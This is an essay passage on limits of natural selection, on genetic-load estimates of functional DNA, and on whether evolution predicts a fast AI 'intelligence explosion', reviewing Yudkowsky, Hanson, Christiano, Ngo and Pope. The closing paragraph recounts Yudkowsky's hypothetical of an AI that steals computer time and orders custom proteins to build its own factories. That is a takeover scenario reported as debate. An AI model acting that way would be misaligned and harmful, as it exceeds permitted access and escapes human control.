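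This extreme case supports Worden on gains, since a population whose genes all depend on one another improves very little. It doesn't support the complexity bound, because all 5 million bases are meaningful by Yudkowsky's definition and selection has to protect every one. A species can have a lot of meaningful DNA to maintain without having gained much information. Real genomes presumably lie between the two extremes, and Hledík and colleagues point to an error in the other direction, because DNA with no detectable selection could hold a good deal of information in total, in tiny fractions of a bit.

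Peck and Waxman prefer to measure how rare an organism's fitness is among all possible organisms. If there are Ω possible types and Q of them are at least as fit as the organism, their measure is close to log₂(Ω/Q). This resembles Kimura's idea of information as the improbability of arising by chance. Nobody has yet calculated their measure for a human.

### The same dispute among geneticists

Biologists have also tried to limit the amount of functional DNA by asking how many harmful mutations a species can tolerate. *The Case for Junk DNA*, published in 2014, contains an argument very close to Yudkowsky's. If selection can remove about one harmful mutation per generation and each person has 70 to 150 new mutations, then at most about 1% of the genome can be functional. The article then raises this limit to 10%, because people seem to sustain between two and ten harmful mutations per generation.

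Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, was answering the ENCODE project, a large survey of biochemical activity in human DNA that had called 80% of the genome functional. He assumed that each mutation lowers fitness independently of the others. With n functional positions and a harmful mutation rate μ at each, average fitness is (1 − 2μ)ⁿ of what a person without any harmful mutations would have. To keep the population steady, people must have 1/(1 − 2μ)ⁿ children each. Even at the lowest mutation rate he considered, a genome that was 80% functional would require 102 children per couple, all but two of whom would die or fail to reproduce. Graur took two children per person as the most a human population could sustain and concluded that no more than 15% of the genome can be functional. (The abstract on PubMed gives 25%.)

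The 15% ceiling assumes that only 4% of mutations in functional DNA are harmful. Graur's own estimate from experiments is 40%. At that rate, even if only 5% of the genome were functional, each couple would need at least 24 children. He acknowledges that if more than a fifth of these mutations were harmful, the ceiling would fall below 2%, which he calls "clearly false", and he infers that the true fraction of harmful mutations must be very small. It seems at least as reasonable to infer that the model is wrong. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* makes a similar calculation, in which 2.2 harmful mutations per person imply 18 children per woman, and concludes that the standard model leaves something out.

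Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, think the mistake is the comparison with a person who has no harmful mutations. If 5% of the genome is functional, the chance that a given person is free of them is about e⁻³²⁰, so nobody like that has ever lived. They compare the average person with the fittest one likely to exist among a billion. If each mutation lowers fitness by s when a person has two copies and by half as much with one, people carry about m = 4nμ/s of them, and the number varies by about √m. The luckiest person in a billion has about 5√m fewer than average, and so has a fitness of

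e^(5√m × s/2) = e^(5√(nμs))

times the average. With a tenth of the genome functional and s at 1%, this is 1.9, whereas a person with no harmful mutations would score 24. If the whole genome were functional, it would be 7.4, which might be hard to achieve, but with s at 0.1% it falls back to 1.9.

MacKay had criticised Worden on similar grounds, for assuming that an animal's genes fix its chance of having children regardless of its competitors. Worden calls this a red herring. But for maintenance, this assumption accounts for most of the difference between Graur's answer and the one Galeota-Sprung and colleagues reach. If animals compete for a limited number of places, many will fail to reproduce anyway, and harmful mutations help determine which ones, so the species doesn't need extra births to make up for each mutation.

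The programs in the 2007 thread included competition too, but they also used truncation selection. That amounts to a strong form of epistasis, because one more mutation doesn't affect an animal's survival unless it pushes the animal into the half that dies. Graur doubts that harmful mutations in humans reinforce each other in this way. In a study he discusses, Sohail and colleagues found that the number of gene-disabling mutations varies between people 7% less than it would if the mutations were independent, as one would expect if selection were removing people with many of them. But Graur points out that for the much more common mutations that alter a protein, the variation is twice what it would be if they were independent.

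The case against Yudkowsky's bound does not depend on truncation selection, so this problem is not a serious one for it. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues assume, as Graur does, that mutations act independently, and they still find no low limit. They take no position on what fraction of the genome is functional and accept that it may be quite low. The evidence that most human DNA is junk comes from comparing genomes, and a limit on what selection can maintain adds little to it.

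## From slow evolution to fast AI: the inference and its critics

Yudkowsky cared about the limits of evolution because of his work on AI. If a process as weak as natural selection could produce the human brain, a competent designer might produce something similar much faster. Most of his case for calling evolution a weak optimizer is in two posts he wrote just before the one on the complexity bound, and it relies on neither the bound nor the speed limit.

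### Why Yudkowsky calls evolution a weak optimizer

Yudkowsky uses "optimizer" to mean any process that finds rare, good designs among a vast number of possible ones. Natural selection does this without foresight. Mutations arise at random, and selection can only favour those that help immediately. In *An Alien God* (2007), he gives the example of the human retina, whose nerves lie in front of its light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through. An engineer could turn the cells round and reroute the nerves in a single revision. A mutation that turned only the cells would blind the animal, and its genes would die out before a second mutation could reroute the nerves.

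Even a useful gene spreads slowly. Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) gives two standard formulas for a mutation whose carriers have 1 + s times as many offspring as non-carriers. The mutation has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, it has a 6% chance of spreading and needs 768 generations to do so. If it dies out, it takes about a hundred generations to occur again in a population of a million. At a 6% chance each time, the average wait for a successful copy is about 1,700 generations, longer than the roughly 920 that copy needs to spread.

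Complex organs take even longer to evolve, because their parts depend on one another. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage to animals that also have gene A, and none to the rest. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and B's chance of spreading is one in a thousand. So A has to become common before selection is likely to spread B, and B has to become common before selection is likely to spread a third gene that needs both.

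Yudkowsky contrasts evolution with a programmer, who can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon and then post the code for others to use, whereas foxes gain nothing when snakes evolve a better venom. Kenyon makes the same comparison in her remark about what a graduate student can do in an hour, though she was not reporting a measurement.

These formulas describe one gene at a time, but a sexual species can spread many independent genes at once. The formulas show that evolution is slow at building things whose parts depend on one another, not that there is a limit on the total information a species can gain. The simulation exceeded that proposed limit but did not refute the narrower claim about interdependent parts.

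A commenter called Jeff raised the issue again in December 2008, under Yudkowsky's post *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. Yudkowsky had written that people could eventually create AI by simulating evolution, but might need a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets. Jeff told him that the failed calculation had ignored the effect of sex, so evolution "is not as slow as you think it is". Yudkowsky answered that he had based his estimate on how long evolution took on Earth, "rather than any numerical calculation".

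So Yudkowsky no longer needed the calculation to call evolution slow. But the history of Earth is only one case, and nothing on Earth was selecting for intelligence in particular. A similar process that someone aimed at intelligence could take much less time.

### The argument from size

One argument from evolution to AI starts with how much design a brain requires. In the 2007 thread, Yudkowsky told Aaronson that a brain becomes more complex as it learns from the world, but its core learning algorithms must fit in 25 megabytes. On that view, the design for general intelligence is no bigger than a modest piece of software.

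Once Aaronson understood the bound, he thought it would be a beautiful argument for one of two conclusions. Either it should be easier than people expect for computers to surpass billions of years of evolution, since evolution never produced the error-correcting codes that would let it maintain more information, or 25 megabytes "is enough for pretty much anything". Yudkowsky did not choose between them, but joked that, by a completely unrelated coincidence, he worked in AI. Both conclusions would encourage someone trying to build an AI, since they imply either that evolution is a weak competitor or that intelligence requires little information.

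Aaronson's choice loses its basis without the bound, but much of the argument from size remains. However much selection can maintain, the genome cannot specify more than the 750 megabytes it contains, which is not a large program today. Estimates of how much DNA is under purifying selection suggest 50 to 80 megabytes for the whole body, and the brain's learning algorithms can only be part of that.

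The implications of a small design are less clear. A genome does nothing without a cell to read it, as one commenter in the thread pointed out by asking how complex the "interpreter" was. More importantly, a short program can be very hard to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 megabytes, and knowing that one of them describes a mind hardly helps to find it.

Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, doubted that insights into intelligence would help much. He commented on *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that some systems are just a mass of details, and that mastering them requires mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that people should first ask whether compact insights exist, and only then whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time. The distinction is fair, but the size of the genome bears only on whether such insights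 exist.

Today's language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. The code that defines and trains such a model is short, as Yudkowsky would have expected. The trained model can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and most of what it contains comes from text that people took centuries to accumulate, which is closer to Hanson's picture.

### The argument from speed

Yudkowsky put more weight on a different argument, which doesn't depend on the length of the design. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) separates what an optimizer improves (the "object level") from how the optimizer works (the "meta level"). In evolution, cats and butterflies are on the object level, and the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection is on the meta level. That cycle stays much the same however good the cats become. The main exceptions are the arrival of cells, DNA and sex, which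 changed how selection works.

Human progress has the same structure in his account. Scientists build on earlier science, but with brains that have hardly changed since the invention of agriculture. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. Yudkowsky thought past growth rates could not be extrapolated across such a change.

In *Life's Story Continues* (2008), Yudkowsky explains why evolution so rarely improves its own methods. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later dies out unless it also benefits its carriers within a generation or two. Life and technology had come this far without recursion, in which an optimizer improves itself, and he expected far more progress once AI added it. *Surprised by Brains*, written the same month, is partly a dialogue set before the rise of human technology. A believer expects brains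 to start an era of intelligent design, while a sceptic imagines only a modest gain in speed.

Yudkowsky concluded that AI would undergo "FOOM", the debate's nickname for a local intelligence explosion, which is a stronger claim than that AI will improve quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of it as a fast, local increase in ability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around.

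Hanson, in *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, replied that Yudkowsky was relying on a new and untested theory, whereas he himself used well-established ideas about innovation. He also tried to test the theory by reasoning that, if changes at the meta level matter most, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky answered that growth in numbers is a poor measure of how fast evolution improves its designs. Wolves that hunt 20% better but burn 10% more energy may spread through the population and leave it smaller than before. Hanson said that if the theory could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had other data for it. Hanson had a point, since the wolf example explains why the fossil record might not show the effect but gives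 no evidence that the effect exists.

The complexity bound came up only in passing in this exchange. Yudkowsky mentioned Williams's idea of a limit on the information selection can maintain, and acknowledged that he had "made some mistakes" in describing the theory. He also expected sex to raise this limit, whereas in 2007 he had said that sex made no difference to the speed limit. The contrast between a fixed optimizer and one that can redesign itself holds whatever the value of either limit.

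Hanson also objected to the word "local". He asked why an innovation made by one AI would not soon spread to others, as innovations do between firms and countries. If it did, the whole economy would speed up together and no single AI would get far ahead. Commenters under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* discuss whether neural networks can share what they learn. Researchers have combined the knowledge of separate networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But one commenter thinks this requires networks that started out the same and shared their early training, which rules out most pairs of large models. AI developers can still share methods, data and the models themselves, so this obstacle only partly answers Hanson.

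### What Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) set out the argument from speed at greater length. Its central question is how much an AI gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky compares this with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below one, the reaction dies out. If k is slightly above one, it grows steadily, as the world economy does, and if k is well above one, it explodes.

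Sceptics argue that improvement gets harder very quickly. If an AI puts in w work and gains only log(w), then reinvesting the gain adds almost nothing, and progress soon stalls. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this is the evolution of humans from earlier apes. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, appeared about 3.2 million years before *Homo erectus*, and *Homo sapiens* followed 1.8 million years after that. If each step in intelligence needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first.

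He concedes that three named fossils are arbitrary markers, so he adds that brain size grew at a steady or somewhat accelerating rate. He also argues that if returns had diminished sharply, other species would have nearly caught up with humans, just as many species have effective poisons and none dominates. This argument is less persuasive than the evidence from brain size, since the first species to develop technology could take over the planet before others caught up.

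A sceptic could also say that humans made steady progress only because selection on brains became much stronger. Yudkowsky thinks selection probably did shift towards brains, but he points out that the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain and not like a new organ. He also returns to the formula for the spread of a gene. A mutation with a very small benefit will almost certainly disappear, so the mutations that did spread must have had a larger benefit. He allows for one exception. A slightly cleverer animal might have attracted many more mates, so that a small gain in intelligence brought a large gain in offspring.

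A speed limit would have helped Yudkowsky most here. At 20 years per generation, 1.8 million years is 90,000 generations, so a limit of one bit per generation would allow only about 11 kilobytes of new design for the whole body between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. The difference would have to be small, however strong selection on brains had been. The limit proved by Hledík, Barton and Tkačik allows up to 600 bits per generation in the example given earlier, or almost 7 megabytes over the same period. They doubt that any species has come close to that rate, but their limit does not rule out a large redesign. Yudkowsky mentions that total selection has mathematical limits but gives no figures. He relies instead on anatomy and on the fact that interdependent genes have to spread one after another.

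To get from selection to engineering, he argues that engineers should find each step easier than selection did, because they can plan ahead and reach designs, such as the wheel, that selection almost never finds. If they took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build the *Homo erectus* AI would already have nearly all of the *Homo sapiens* one.

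The inference has a gap that he partly anticipates. Engineers might find the early steps vastly easier than evolution did and the last step only slightly easier, so the last step could take them just as long. He considers this unlikely without specific evidence for it. If it happened, he says, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, as they had done with chess. Something similar seems to have happened with language models. They learn from human writing and never pass through a stage that resembles an earlier hominid, so the timing of human evolution is weak evidence of how fast they should improve.

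### Critics of the comparison with evolution

In *Information theory and FOOM*, Phil Goetz (2009) accepts that evolution is slow and expects an even larger intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did. About 64% of protein domains, the modules from which cells build proteins, evolved before complex cells split from bacteria some two billion years ago. Goetz concludes that evolution has been adding information ever more slowly while producing intelligence ever faster, so each new piece of information must be worth more than the last. He suggests that half of the information in human DNA might make a bacterium, and 95 to 99% would make a chimpanzee. Scientists, by contrast, get less and less from each new piece of data. If an AI used information as evolution does, it could discover far more from what people already know.

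Goetz calls the comparison between producing intelligence and producing knowledge a weak point. His measure of information is also weak. He assumes that nearly all the information in a genome lies in protein domains, but Christmas and colleagues found that most of the protected bases they could identify lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. Evolution may have moved from inventing proteins to changing when and where cells make them, without slowing down.

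In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed that the human leap implies sudden jumps in AI. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of human ones and are useless at technology, but selection on their ancestors rewarded survival and reproduction in their own surroundings and barely rewarded skill at science or technology. A few simple changes could therefore greatly improve an ability that nothing had yet optimized. AI companies optimize for usefulness from the start, so Christiano expected them to find the easy improvements early and to progress more smoothly.

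This objection weakens Yudkowsky's use of the fossil record more than the failure of the bound does. His formula for the spread of genes shows that each successful mutation increased fitness, but not how much it added to the ability to do science. Christiano's argument makes a sudden jump from a weak AI to an overwhelming one less likely, but smooth progress could still be very fast.

Others think that culture caused the leap. In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had once found fairly convincing the argument that AI would take off because humans had. He changed his mind because he came to think the human case depended partly on a sharp cultural shift that AI training would not repeat. Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages of its own, since a developer can run more of an AI but nobody can enlarge a human brain or join several together.

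Quintin Pope develops the cultural objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly exceed what training put into it, as human abilities exceeded what evolution had put into the genome. Pope attributes the human case to culture. Animals learn a great deal in their lifetimes but lose nearly all of it when they die. Culture let humans pass their learning on, so it accumulated over thousands of years. AI training never had the bottleneck that culture removed, because it writes what a model learns directly into weights that developers can copy. Pope accepts that developers usually train each new model from scratch. But they already use most of their computing power on one large training run, after working out the best method on small models, whereas nearly all of evolution's effort went into separate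 lifetimes.

Yudkowsky had described the same bottleneck in 2008, when he wrote that what a cat learns is lost when it dies. He and Pope largely agree about why humans pulled ahead. Pope's argument is a reason not to expect AI to repeat that particular jump, but it doesn't settle what happens when AI systems begin to improve the methods that produce them. It also describes AI as it was in early 2023. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and an AI that works on a problem for days may learn things that are never stored in its weights. If developers found a way to keep and combine that learning, AI could gain much as humans did from culture.

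### What an intelligence explosion would require

We cannot determine from fossils whether AI systems that help with AI research would bring k above one. Faster research would not be enough to show it either. If AI doubles the speed of research and later models add nothing more, progress stays at the new speed. An explosion requires each improvement in the models to shorten the time to the next, and comparing only two periods cannot show that.

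The slow parts of research also limit its overall speed. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work, including many of the parts it is worst at.

Work in the physical world, such as building chip factories, could also hold an AI back. In the explosion Yudkowsky imagined in 2013, the AI avoids this delay at first by rewriting its software and buying or stealing time on other computers. Once those gains run out, it is clever enough to order custom proteins by email and use them to build its own molecular factories. The scenario therefore depends on how far an AI can get by improving its software and using existing computers.
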